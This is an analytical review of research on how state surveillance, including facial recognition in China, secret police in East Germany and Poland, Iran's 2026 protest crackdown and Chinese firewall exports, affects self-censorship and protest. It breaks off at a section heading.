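In November 2023, 5,025 people completed an online survey in which Karpa randomly gave each of them plain instructions, a reminder that the government can access information about online activity, or an assurance that encryption kept their answers confidential. They then said whether four things were generally justified: joining protests for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and working more than 50 hours a week. They could also choose "prefer not to answer", which Karpa treats as self-censorship.

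The reminder raised the average refusal rate on the three political questions by 3.3 percentage points, from about 31%. It made no difference to the question about working hours, so it did not put people off answering questions in general. Most of the effect came from the question about protests, where refusals rose from about 29% to 33%. The rise on sanctions could be due to chance, and the rise on the invasion was only marginally significant.

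The three-point effect is small, but the experiment measures only what one short text adds to the caution that people in Kazakhstan already had. The 31% who refused without a reminder presumably include both frightened people and people with no opinion, and the experiment cannot separate them.

The reminder mainly affected people who follow foreign news. Their refusals to answer rose by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 for everyone else, although overall they were about 12 points more willing to answer than other people. Karpa thinks the reminder affected them more because they know better which subjects are dangerous, but accepts that the others may already have been so guarded that a reminder could change little. Either way, surveillance seems to affect some of the people whom censorship misses.

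The promise of encryption had no measurable effect. Karpa suggests that people may feel a loss of privacy more strongly than a gain, but the respondents also had good reason to doubt the promise, because they received payment through their phone numbers, which the state can trace to a name.

### When the effect fades, and when it doesn't

Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied a longer period in China. Two pilot surveillance projects coincided with two national social surveys, creating a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers decide who is exposed. New surveillance significantly increased routine compliance with the regime, as people policed themselves and watched each other. The effect then weakened, and further surveillance could not sustain it. Chen and Zhan argue that people got used to being watched and reassessed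 the risk of not complying.

People will lower that estimate only if they see others break the rules without being punished. They probably see this often with minor offences, but should see it much less with organising or petitioning, because the police keep visiting people who do these things.

Activists describe a lasting fear. Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, and two British-based academics gathered testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states. All had been targets of digital surveillance, according to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*. The resulting UN report came out in April 2026.

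Some activists under surveillance limit contact with partners and donors because they fear guilt by association, and some whistleblowers become reluctant to talk to journalists, according to *Constant Digital Monitoring Is Quieting Public Voices Worldwide* (Romero, 2026). The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* describes groups that keep working but drop critical words from their publications and call human rights work neutral "aid". Others have deleted their websites and archives to protect their staff (Romero, 2026, *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance*). Groups that withdraw from social media also become less visible to donors and can lose the money they need to survive.

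Everyone who gave testimony had been a target, so the study is good evidence of how silence spreads through an organisation, but it cannot show how common this is.

### What informers left behind in East Germany

The damage done by surveillance can outlast the regime. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2020) studies the effects of Stasi spying after German reunification. Simply comparing areas with many and few informers would mislead if the Stasi had recruited most heavily in places that were already poor or distrustful. The paper therefore compares places on either side of administrative borders, where the density of informers changed but local conditions should have been similar. It combines this with an instrumental variable, something that affects how many informers a place had but has no other connection with the outcome.

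In parts of East Germany where the Stasi had more spies, people trusted each other and public institutions less after reunification. They also had lower incomes, higher unemployment and less self-employment. Low trust makes it harder to organise against a government, but the economic losses also hurt the ruler.

Digital surveillance may do less social damage than spying in person. In an experiment with more than 500 Chinese students, reported in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2019), both discouraged participation, but digital surveillance was less likely to lower students' trust in other people or their belief in the regime's legitimacy. Xu found consistent evidence in a national survey and in the period after the 2015 Tianjin explosions, when surveillance and repression intensified. Still, students who have just read about surveillance may react differently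 from people who have lived with informers for forty years.

### Anger in communist Poland

Hager and Krakowski (2022) argue in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* that surveillance can also cause protests. They compared declassified records of secret police officers in Upper Silesia, an industrial region of Poland, with 276 protests organised between 1980 and 1986 under the banner of Solidarność, the independent trade union. Only 49 of the region's 297 municipalities had an officer at any time between 1945 and 1989.

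Places with more officers had more protests, but the police may have sent officers where they expected trouble. Hager and Krakowski first used a form of difference-in-differences, the method Xu applied to county budgets. Each additional officer was associated with an increase in protests of 0.16 standard deviations, a measure of how much protest numbers normally vary. The method removes lasting differences between towns, but the police could still have added officers in towns that were becoming restless. The estimate also effectively rests on only 182 of the 2,079 yearly observations.

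To deal with this, the study used Catholic priests as an instrumental variable. From 1946 the secret police pressed priests to spy, often by finding compromising information about them. Corrupted priests used confessions to learn secrets that the police could use to blackmail other people into informing. In the Katowice area, the number of police informers rose from two to 14 in two months of 1952, largely because of such priests.

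The Church opposed this programme and had sent most of the priests to their parishes before it began, usually to fill vacancies. Whether a town had a priest the police could corrupt was therefore close to chance. If towns with corrupted priests later had both more officers and more protests, the officers probably caused the additional protests, provided that the priests did not affect protest in some other way. Hager and Krakowski found that neither data from an 1871 census nor acts of resistance before 1949 predicted where the police corrupted priests.

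*Does State Repression Spark Protests?* originally estimated that each additional officer raised protests by about 0.15 standard deviations, but the calculation contained an error. It had two stages, one linking priests to officers and the other linking officers to protests, and it adjusted for factors such as local wealth only in the first. When Hager and Krakowski (2024) corrected their paper by adjusting for these factors in both stages, the estimate fell to 0.04, with a plausible range of roughly −0.06 to 0.14. They point out that the sample is small and that this was only one of several pieces of evidence. Even so, the evidence that surveillance caused the protests is now much weaker than the original paper suggested.

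Another result still held after the correction. Where there were more officers, people did more productive work on the unpaid Saturdays that the state called voluntary. Hager and Krakowski interpret shirking on these days as sabotage, and argue that opposition groups discouraged it to avoid giving the regime a reason for violence. But the Saturday data end in 1979, the year before workers founded Solidarność, so fear seems at least as good an explanation. The activist Eugeniusz Gatnar recalled that he took care to validate his tram tickets and never to cross on a red light because the secret police were following him.

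The evidence that surveillance provokes anger comes largely from the testimonies of 62 dissidents, in which anger was the emotion most closely associated with words about surveillance. Because these people resisted, the sample probably leaves out those whom surveillance frightened into giving up. The testimonies also suggest that, where anyone might be an informer, some people resisted openly to prove that they were not. One dissident went on a public hunger strike to end such suspicions. In Kuran's model, clearing one's name in this way would be an extra reward for siding with the opposition, which lowers a person's threshold for joining a protest.

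Surveillance seems most likely to anger people when it is constant, they know about it, and the spies are their neighbours. Anger also seems more likely when people have an organisation to join, as in Upper Silesia, where about a quarter of the population belonged to Solidarność in 1981. Software that nobody notices should provoke less anger. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) argue that people's reactions depend on how intrusive a measure is and whether they realise the state intends it for control. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, a survey experiment in China, learning about digital control only slightly strengthened people's negative feelings but greatly reduced their positive ones. A government whose surveillance is exposed may therefore lose goodwill without facing an angry crowd.

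### Masks, small gatherings and private chats

Determined protesters can try to make themselves harder to identify. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Çetinkaya and Lubrani, 2026) compares Turkey, Serbia and Georgia, where protests have continued despite growing surveillance. Protesters have masked their faces, avoided recognisable symbols, rotated their organisers and split into smaller gatherings at different times and places. They coordinate through encrypted messages and temporary accounts.

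In Turkey, people who protested after the imprisonment of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, often faced legal trouble long afterwards. Students and young activists kept protesting, but journalists, academics and public employees increasingly withdrew or censored themselves. Young people also led the large protests in Serbia that followed the collapse of a railway station canopy in Novi Sad. The Serbian authorities invested in facial recognition and put pressure on selected people instead of making mass arrests. In Georgia, protesters against a "foreign agents" law won a policy response in 2023 and 2024. Police filming and other monitoring then increased, which may make people think harder about joining the next protest.

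Çetinkaya and Lubrani conclude that surveillance changes who protests more than whether anyone does. Their comparison is short and has no counts of who attended, and students are also prominent in protests in many places with little surveillance. But delayed punishment makes their explanation somewhat more plausible, since a teacher on a state salary has more to lose six months later than a student does.

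The precautions protesters take against surveillance affect crowd size in different ways. A mask makes joining safer, so it should reduce how many others people need to see protesting before they join, which may be why some governments have made it a crime to cover one's face at a protest. Rotating organisers makes it harder to stop a protest by detaining a few people. But splitting into smaller gatherings hides how many people are protesting. If 1,000 people fill one square, someone who would only join a crowd of at least 500 can see that the crowd is big enough. If they hold 20 gatherings of 50, that person stays at home.

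Private chats have a similar drawback, because organisers mostly reach people they already trust. Romero reports that groups which split up their work for safety struggle to find new supporters. The safety of a private chat also depends on the service that carries it. HRIC reports that one activist told the UN researchers that the Chinese authorities "have data on everyone", and links the remark to the records that WeChat and the payment app Alipay generate.

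Others stay on public platforms and disguise what they mean. In May 2026 a joke spread on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that portrayed Xi Jinping as a tortoise on top of a utility pole, high up but precarious. Such a joke can show people that others share their opinion, which preference falsification normally hides, but it is much less useful for telling them where and when to meet.

Not everyone can disguise what they do online. After police arrested the 97 Tibetans over videos in their own language, many others stopped all online activity, because using Tibetan was enough to attract attention. People seem most likely to adapt if they are already committed and still have a tool that the police cannot easily defeat. Those with more to lose, or without such a tool, are more likely to go quiet.

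### Surveys taken under the fear they measure

Much of this evidence comes from asking people questions in countries where they may worry about who reads the answers. Karpa's experiment measures this worry, so the worry does not spoil the result. But the survey misses anyone too frightened to take part. Of the 28,201 people who started, most dropped out or failed the quality checks. Most of the dropouts left in the first few pages, before they saw any reminder.

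Chen and Zhan's findings on compliance are more open to doubt, because people who have just noticed new surveillance may become more careful about what they tell an interviewer, whether or not they behave differently in the street. The later decline could also mean that they relaxed with interviewers. Xu's student experiment and the work on emotions have the same weakness. Festic, Buchi and colleagues found that monitoring also leads people in a democratic society to censor themselves, so the effect is unlikely to be just a product of surveys in dictatorships.

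Fear can also make a government's policies look more popular than they are. Without a reminder of surveillance, 25% of Karpa's respondents said that Russia's invasion was justified, 43% said it was not, and the rest declined to answer. A poll that counted only those who answered would therefore show 37% support. With a reminder a few lines long, the same calculation gives 40%, mainly because fewer people were willing to say that the invasion was unjustified. The difference is small and might partly be chance.

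Fear affected the German and Polish studies least, because Germans answered questions about trust after the Stasi had gone and the Polish figures come from archives. However, both studies concern human informers, so they are less informative about cameras and phones than the other evidence is.

Even approval of surveillance is hard to interpret. In the World Values Survey's 2017–2022 round, 60.6% of people in China said the government should definitely or probably have the right to monitor emails and other online messages, compared with 31.6% in Kazakhstan. Karpa suggests approving of surveillance may be a way to cope with it. Some respondents may have answered sincerely, while others may have approved because they assumed the government would see their answer.

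## Measured effects on unrest, and mass protests that happened anyway

Surveys record what people will tell an interviewer. To find out whether surveillance reduces protest, researchers have to count protests and compare places with more and less surveillance. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023; not the censorship study of the same name) does this for facial recognition in China.

"AI-tocracy" measures unrest in China using 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. It measures surveillance using 28,023 contracts that police and other security bodies signed with makers of facial recognition software, drawn from almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The paper compares 344 prefectures quarter by quarter.

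"Unrest" covers more than protests here. GDELT also records demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as a threat to boycott something. By the paper's own averages, only about a quarter of the events were protests. (Those averages imply nearly 20,000 events in total, so they must come from a different count.)

### Police buy the software after unrest

When a prefecture had one standard deviation more unrest, its police bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 of a contract. Because most unrest happens in a few places, one standard deviation is about 18 events, while the average quarter has 2.4. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back, so the police were probably reacting to events.

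A factory closure could cause both unrest and a rise in security spending. Beraja and colleagues therefore also used weather as an instrumental variable, much as the Polish study used priests. Weather can affect whether people turn out, but it has no obvious direct connection with buying software. This gave a larger effect of about 0.38. However, the calculation splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24, so 0.24 is the safer figure. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, by about 0.44 standard deviations.

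### Testing the software with the weather

Whether the software then reduces unrest is harder to establish. Police buy it where there has been unrest, and unrest in one quarter tends to continue into the next, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Dizikes (2023), in *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, notes that the economists accept they "cannot directly estimate the effect". They instead asked whether, when something outside the government's control makes protest more likely, the increase is smaller in places that already have the software.

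They used the weather again, in four steps:

1. They collected 18 daily measurements, such as rain, wind, fog and thunder, from 260 weather stations, and gave each prefecture the readings from its nearest station.
2. A statistical method called LASSO, which discards weak predictors, searched for combinations of weather that predicted unrest. It could also take account of whether there was unrest anywhere else in China that day. The strongest predictor was thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere.
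3. They added up the predicted events in each quarter. A prefecture with a high total had weather that favoured unrest.
4. They checked whether such weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more software.

The equation, leaving out the terms that remove lasting differences between prefectures and national trends, is

unrest = aS + bW + cSW,

where S is the stock of police software bought up to the previous quarter and W is how far the weather favoured unrest. Both are in standard deviations from the average. The estimates were b = 0.92 and c = −0.23, so the effect of the weather is 0.92 − 0.23S.

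| What the police had already bought | Rise in unrest from one standard deviation more favourable weather |
|---|---|
| An average amount of software | 0.92 |
| One standard deviation more software | 0.69 |
| Two standard deviations more software | 0.46 |
| One standard deviation more of software and cameras combined | 0.34 |

A one-standard-deviation increase in software cuts the effect of weather on unrest by a quarter. Beraja and colleagues say that software and cameras together cut it by half, though their estimates imply about 60%. Cameras without the software had no effect, which may be because police gain more from knowing who was in a crowd than from having a film of it.

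Weather alone did not predict local unrest well. The method worked mainly because it combined local weather with unrest elsewhere, so the result is largely about whether a town joins in on a day when there is already unrest in other towns.

### The placebo test and the fall in police hiring

Prefectures that buy a lot of police facial recognition software may also be richer or better run, which could itself reduce unrest. To check this, Beraja and colleagues ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis with facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and state banks, which do not use it to look for protesters. If police purchases were only a sign of good local government, these other purchases should also appear to reduce unrest.

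The estimate for these purchases was −0.04, about a fifth of the police figure and too small to tell apart from zero. Because both kinds of purchase built up over time, this also makes it less likely that protest was simply becoming less sensitive to the weather over the years. But the plausible ranges of the two estimates overlap, so part of the police effect could still have some other cause. In a similar check, neither past unrest nor having a leader with good chances of promotion changed how a place responded to the weather.

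Police hiring gives some evidence that departments used the software. A year after buying it, they hired significantly fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Departments would be unlikely to reorganise around software they did not use, but they might have hired fewer people because they had spent the money. Controlling for earlier hiring left the effect on unrest almost unchanged.

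### How much weight the estimate can bear

The main estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so it just misses the 5% threshold that researchers normally use. Its plausible range runs from almost no effect to a halving of the weather's influence. Two of the paper's four versions, those that adjust for population, pass the 5% threshold. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but the size remains uncertain.

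A bigger problem is that the unrest data come from news reports about a country that censors its news. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. The study found similar results for protests, demands and threats, even though censors should care more about some of these than others. Its counts were also close to those from Radio Free Asia. But a posting experiment by King and colleagues found that censors deleted posts for being about a protest. If police forces that buy more software also keep more protests out of the news, the data would show a fall in unrest that never happened. The placebo test does little to rule this out, because hospitals and schools do not censor reports of protests.

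The contracts, like other procurement records, also do not show whether the police used what they bought. The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of police facial recognition contracts in Xinjiang, the most heavily watched region in the country. The data end in 2020, so they cover the facial recognition of that period but not what language models could add.

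Beraja and colleagues say they do not take their findings to mean that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. The popular summary that "AI works" against dissent is stronger than a study of thunder's effect on unrest can support.

### What the contracts did for the companies

The second half of *AI-tocracy* examines whether buying software to control unrest also makes the industry better at producing it, which would make the government's next purchase more useful. Beraja and colleagues looked at companies whose first police contract came from a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these companies produced about ten more software products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of 49%.

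Some of this was commercial software, such as visual recognition for shops. The increase was significantly larger than for companies that won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. Companies without contracts did not seem to do worse as a result. One likely reason is that police contracts give companies access to large amounts of data. One contract in Heilongjiang province was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

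The number of products is a crude measure because it includes major upgrades, and the paper describes the new software as mostly small inventions. The classification of products as government or commercial was also only 72% accurate. Still, the pattern suggests that Chinese police demand has helped pay for a technology that then becomes available to other buyers.

### Cameras and the 200-metre limit

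*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, provides the best check on these results because it measures both cameras and protests differently. It uses image-recognition software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view photographs from 577,637 locations. It then compares the resulting map with 136,330 protests, almost 15 times as many as Beraja and colleagues had.

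Protests were less common near cameras, but only in the most heavily watched spots and only within 200 metres. They appeared to increase slightly between 200 and 400 metres away, and there was no effect beyond that. Some people who would have gathered outside a government office with many cameras apparently gathered round the corner instead. Moving a protest this way doesn't change the number of protests in the city, but it may still help the police if fewer passers-by see the crowd and join it.

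By contrast, cities whose police had bought more facial recognition had clearly fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The paper's explanation is that a visible camera makes people cautious when they are near it, while software that can identify people lets police reach organisers before a protest grows.

In both studies, cameras alone did not reduce a city's protests, facial recognition was associated with fewer protests, and the combination had the largest effect. The finding on cameras is more convincing because the studies measured cameras differently, one by counting purchases and the other by examining photographs of streets. Both measured facial recognition by purchases, and the 2026 paper reports an association. Cities that buy the software may also tighten control in other ways, such as by tracking their own grid workers, which research described by the Population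 Studies and Training Center links to fewer protests.

### Counting protests as the censors delete them

The most regular public count of Chinese protests comes from *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) by Freedom House, an American organisation that campaigns for democracy. Freedom House has collected cases since June 2022 from news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media, concentrating on protests in public places.

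| Period | Events counted | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,704 | |
| 2025 | 5,343 | +44% |
| July–September 2025 | 1,392 | +45% |
| April–June 2026 | 846 | −45% |
| July–September 2026 | 948 | −33% |

The latest total is 16,845 events since the count began, according to *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

The number of recorded protests in China rose quickly until the end of 2025 and then fell sharply, but censorship makes it unclear whether protest itself rose or fell. On 12 February 2026, China's internet regulator ordered platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that this halved the number of protest posts on Douyin between March and June, compared with the year before. If all its sources had shrunk by half, the 846 events it counted would be equivalent to about 1,700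 under the old conditions, slightly more than the roughly 1,540 it counted in the same months of 2025. Other sources may have shrunk less, in which case protest may have fallen.

The same problem affects *AI-tocracy*. If a city had bought a surveillance system in early 2026, its recorded protests would probably have dropped soon afterwards, whether or not the system had any effect. *Unveiling the Dynamics of Censorship, COVID-19 Regulations, and Protest* (2023) describes a related bias. When researchers collect posts from Chinese platforms after the event, they find mostly the less sensitive protests, because censors have removed posts about the rest. The study instead used censored articles and a Chinese-language forum on Reddit.

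Surveillance has not stopped ordinary protest in China. In the third quarter of 2026, workers led 44% of the recorded protests, homeowners 27% and rural residents 9%. Most workers' protests concerned unpaid wages, and more than half took place on building sites. Protests against land seizures and forced demolition increased about fivefold between 2023 and 2025. These protesters mostly want something from an employer, a property company or a local official. Lorentzen argues that China's regime uses small protests to find out where people are angry, which would give it less reason to prevent them all.

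Some larger protests also form without an organiser or advance planning, so watchlists do little to prevent them. Since 2024 Freedom House has recorded at least 28 cases in which one person's death or injury brought hundreds of people onto the streets, usually to condemn how officials had handled it. In June 2026 a case of animal abuse set off a major protest in Chongqing.

### The White Paper protests of 2022

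Protest counts in China looked unremarkable in the months before the country's largest recent wave of protest. Freedom House counted 668 events from June to September 2022, nearly all offline, with at least 8,755 participants (Washington Times, 2022). That is about 13 people per event, although the true average was probably higher.

In October 2022, China was in the third year of its "zero-Covid" policy, under which officials locked down whole neighbourhoods to stop the virus. That month, a man named Peng Lifa hung banners on Sitong Bridge in Beijing that denounced the controls and called Xi Jinping a dictator. He acted alone, so there was no network for the police to detect. A court later sentenced him to nine years in prison, according to CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks restrictions on civil society.

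On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the residents, which officials denied. Protests broke out in several cities over the following days. Protesters called for an end to lockdowns, and some also made political demands. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the protests their name.

Blank sheets of paper were a good response to censorship because they contained no forbidden words. The police had to either arrest people for holding paper or let them continue. Everyone knew what the sheets meant, so strangers could see that they shared an opinion. In Kuran's terms, this made it easier to admit a private preference that millions had been hiding.

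These protests happened when China was tracking people's movements more closely than before the pandemic, through health codes that could stop them from travelling. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that a system built to identify individuals had difficulty handling a mass response to a shared frustration. The health codes may even have helped create that response, since they imposed the same restrictions on people who had never met and gave them the same complaint.

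On 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of controls since the pandemic began. It is impossible to say how much the protests contributed, because the controls were also seriously damaging the economy. The protests also had mixed causes, according to the Reddit study. The government then detained or pressured some participants and censored discussion of the protests. Surveillance failed to prevent them, but it probably made participants easier to find afterwards.

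### Iran's hijab cameras

In September 2022 Jina Mahsa Amini, a young woman, died in custody after Iranian authorities arrested her for allegedly breaking the compulsory hijab law. Protests followed across Iran under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom". The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) reports that the authorities kept arresting, prosecuting and in some cases executing people after the large protests had ended. The mission concluded that the state had committed crimes against humanity, including the persecution of women.

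The government also installed street cameras with AI software to detect women who did not cover their hair. This is easier than predicting who will organise a protest, because the offence is visible and the police do not need to guess what anyone intends. But women continued to go out uncovered, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* reports that the cameras were failing to stop them even before the uprising of 2026.

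The number of women who broke the rule probably mattered more than the quality of the cameras. If the authorities can punish 1,000 women a day and 2,000 go out uncovered, each has a 50% chance of being punished. If 200,000 do, the chance falls to 0.5%. Better cameras might identify all 200,000, but the limit of 1,000 depends on officers, courts and the willingness of shopkeepers and officials to help. Each woman who joins in also makes it slightly safer for the others, so the habit can spread as a protest does.

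### The uprising of January 2026

On 28 December 2025, protests over the economic crisis and falling living standards began in Iran. They reached all 31 provinces, and protesters soon demanded political change. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) gives the fullest account of the government's response, although Iran refused to let the mission into the country.

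At first the government was conciliatory. On 29 December President Masoud Pezeshkian said officials should listen to the protesters and asked the interior minister to talk to their representatives. On 3 January the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, distinguished protesters from "rioters", who he said should be put in their place. By then security forces had already killed at least 28 people, according to a human rights group that the mission considered credible.

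On the evening of 8 January, the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines while millions of people were on the streets. The killing increased sharply soon afterwards. Iran's National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to end the protests "without any restraint". Witnesses in Tehran and two nearby cities saw them fire into crowds with rifles and heavy machine guns. A source said surgeons at a hospital in Isfahan had to remove the eyes of about 450 injured protesters.

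The blackout shows that the government expected little from surveillance at this stage, since it also cut off the messages and phone data that the security services could have used. Protesters could no longer see how large the crowds were elsewhere, which should have discouraged them, but they also could not see how many people the security forces were killing, and seeing that might have frightened them more.

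The protests were the largest in Iran since the 1979 revolution. Iran International's *UN fact-finding mission urges Iran accountability for deadly crackdown* (2026) reported that the UN mission called the response the deadliest crackdown on protesters since the revolution. The state survived by shooting people, an old form of suppression. Khamenei was still in power when the United States and Israel killed him in an airstrike on 28 February, at the start of a war.

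### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll vary by a factor of ten. Iran Human Rights rejected the official figure in *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026), the day after the government published it. *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* (2026), a briefing that collects figures from several sources, includes higher estimates.

| Who gave the figure | Date | Deaths |
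|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities | 21 January 2026 | 3,117, including security forces and 690 people they called rioters |
| Iran Human Rights | 22 January 2026 | At least 3,428 documented killings |
| Human rights news agency cited in the bulletin | 28 January 2026 | 6,221 confirmed and 17,091 under investigation |
| Other estimates in the bulletin | Mid-January 2026 | About 12,000 to 20,000 |
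| Human rights group cited by the UN mission | March 2026 report | Over 7,000, including more than 230 children |
| *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* | April 2026 | Possibly more than 30,000 |

The lower independent figures count deaths that groups have documented, so they are minimums. The higher ones are estimates whose methods are harder to check. Over 7,000 is the best-supported minimum, and the real number is probably higher because the blackout made deaths difficult to record. Families also had to pay large sums to get bodies back, and witnesses told the UN mission that officials made some families say their relatives had belonged to the Basij, a state militia. If so, the official breakdown would count some dead protesters as members of the security forces, making it unreliable even if the total were right.

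### Finding the protesters afterwards

The Iranian authorities kept looking for participants after the streets had emptied. A human rights group cited by the UN mission estimated that the authorities had arrested more than 50,000 people by mid-February. The intelligence arm of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, reported that security agencies had summoned at least 11,000 people by 26 January. The judiciary said on 17 February that it had received 10,538 cases for prosecution and issued more than 8,800 indictments.

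Police need a name to summon someone, so the 11,000 summonses suggest that the authorities identified many people from records, informers, interrogations or images. It is unclear how many they identified through facial recognition or phone data. Some methods were much older, and wounds such as metal pellets in the face could identify protesters without any photo matching. Security officers raided a hospital in Ilam on 4 January and beat injured protesters there, and later reports described the arrest of medical staff who had treated the wounded.

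These numbers are large, but small compared with the crowds. If two million people took part, for illustration, 50,000 arrests would amount to one participant in 40, and the others could reasonably hope to avoid arrest. But someone deciding whether to join the next protest may think more about a neighbour who received a summons a month after going home than about the average risk.

### Why identifying people helps less when everyone is angry

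A government that wants to stop a protest early has to find the people who would start it, which is easiest when few people are willing to go first. In Granovetter's example of a crowd in a square, one person has a threshold of 0, meaning they would riot alone, and everyone else needs to see somebody else join first. If the police have a 90% chance of finding that instigator, they have a 90% chance of preventing the riot.

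Now suppose a shared grievance, such as a long lockdown or a collapsing currency, cuts everyone's threshold to a tenth of what it was, rounded down. Ten people now have a threshold of 0, ten have a threshold of 1, and so on up to 9. If the police miss even one of the ten people with a threshold of 0, that person's protest brings in those with a threshold of 1, and soon everyone still free has joined. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%, so the police are much more likely to fail than before, even though the software is just as good.

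Suppose the police can stop a protest in any one city 90% of the time, and the same grievance could set one off in 30 cities. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of stopping all 30 would be about 4%. In reality, one national alert might help the police everywhere, but a shared grievance also makes their mistakes more likely to happen at once. A protest in one city can then encourage people in others, as happened on Weibo between 2009 and 2013.

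A ruler with good data can arrest a few opponents and spend less on everybody else, as Xu (2020) describes, but only while most people are content enough to stay at home. When most people share a complaint, there is no longer a small group to pick out, and the ruler has to give way, as China did on lockdowns, or use force against the whole crowd, as Iran did.

The two cases are a selective sample, because protests that surveillance prevented do not appear in any list of uprisings. They are compatible with the estimates in *AI-tocracy*, which cover thousands of mostly local events and exclude the few that GDELT recorded at the national level. Software that makes a town somewhat less likely to join ordinary unrest may do little in the rare month when people in every province are ready to protest.

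A government could try to punish more people by automating penalties. Officials in Henan used red health codes this way against bank depositors, and software could impose fines or block travel for far larger numbers. But a penalty that falls on hundreds of thousands of people gives them all the same grievance, including many who would not otherwise have protested. Iran's hijab cameras and China's lockdowns had this weakness. Automatic penalties are safest for the ruler when they fall on a group small enough that nobody else feels threatened.

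## How the tools spread to other governments, including elected ones

Most governments can buy these systems instead of developing them. Chinese companies sell versions of what they built for China's police and censors, and American and European companies have supplied both China and some of its customers. Elected governments use some of the same tools at protests, although their courts and newspapers can press them to explain why.

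### A commercial Great Firewall

Geedge Networks mainly sells internet filtering, but a 2025 leak revealed that it had also researched how to predict people's behaviour. Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall, co-founded the company in 2018 and became its chief scientist. Much of its staff came from MESA, a laboratory at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*.

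Its core product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, which telecom operators install on their networks to scan, filter or block almost all of a country's internet traffic. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) describes a companion program that lets security agencies search the traffic records, for example for VPN users, and write new blocking rules from the results. Another program lets the customer's staff choose which VPNs to block without having to understand the inspection software.

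The most useful feature against unrest may be a shared list of VPN servers. When one customer's equipment detects a server, Geedge can add it to the list, and other customers can block it almost immediately. China drove users to VPNs when it blocked Instagram in 2014. A government with an up-to-date list could block an app with less risk of doing the same.

Geedge's employees manage its customers' systems remotely from China, and the company shares data on those customers' internet users with students at MESA, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025).

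The leaked files name four foreign customers and refer to at least one more that researchers have not identified. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million working web domains from the files and tested each one 25 times to see whether networks in several countries blocked it.

| Customer | What the leak and other reports show | Domains blocked in the tests |
|---|---|---|
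| Kazakhstan | One of the company's first clients | Not tested, as the researchers had no access |
| Ethiopia | Geedge's system deployed | Not tested, as the researchers had no access |
| Pakistan | Geedge's system replaced a Canadian one in 2023 | 113,796 |
| Myanmar | Equipment at the main internet exchange points, monitoring up to 81 million connections at once | 3,131 |

*Exporting the Great Firewall*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, reports a figure of 81 million, but this counts connections, and one phone can open dozens at a time. The blocking totals don't measure political censorship, since one leaked file of adult websites contains more than 24,000 of the blocked domains. The tests show what a country blocks but not whose equipment does the blocking. The evidence for that is the leaked records of Geedge's work.

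There is now good evidence that Geedge's product is related to China's Great Firewall. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built a working copy of the gateway from the leaked code, identified quirks in how it handles traffic, and used them to find similar systems inside the Great Firewall.

It is less clear how customers have used Geedge's equipment. Tong and Cai found little in the leak about prices or contracts, and no explicit instructions from the Chinese state. They note that there is no direct evidence yet that Myanmar's military government has used the equipment to target activists, although it has the capacity to do so.

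Western companies also supply this market. Pakistan's previous firewall, installed in 2018, used technology from the Canadian company Sandvine. Its replacement combines Geedge's technology with components from Niagara Networks in the United States and Thales in France, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). Thales replied that it had no role in the product's surveillance function and that the Chinese software could work without its component (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025).

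Pakistan also has an interception system based on technology from the German company Utimaco. An official who enters a phone number can get the phone's location, calls and text messages. Amnesty International says this lets the government spy on more than four million people at once. A journalist who published a story about corruption told Amnesty that officials questioned anyone he phoned, so he now goes months without speaking to his family.

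### Who buys Chinese facial recognition

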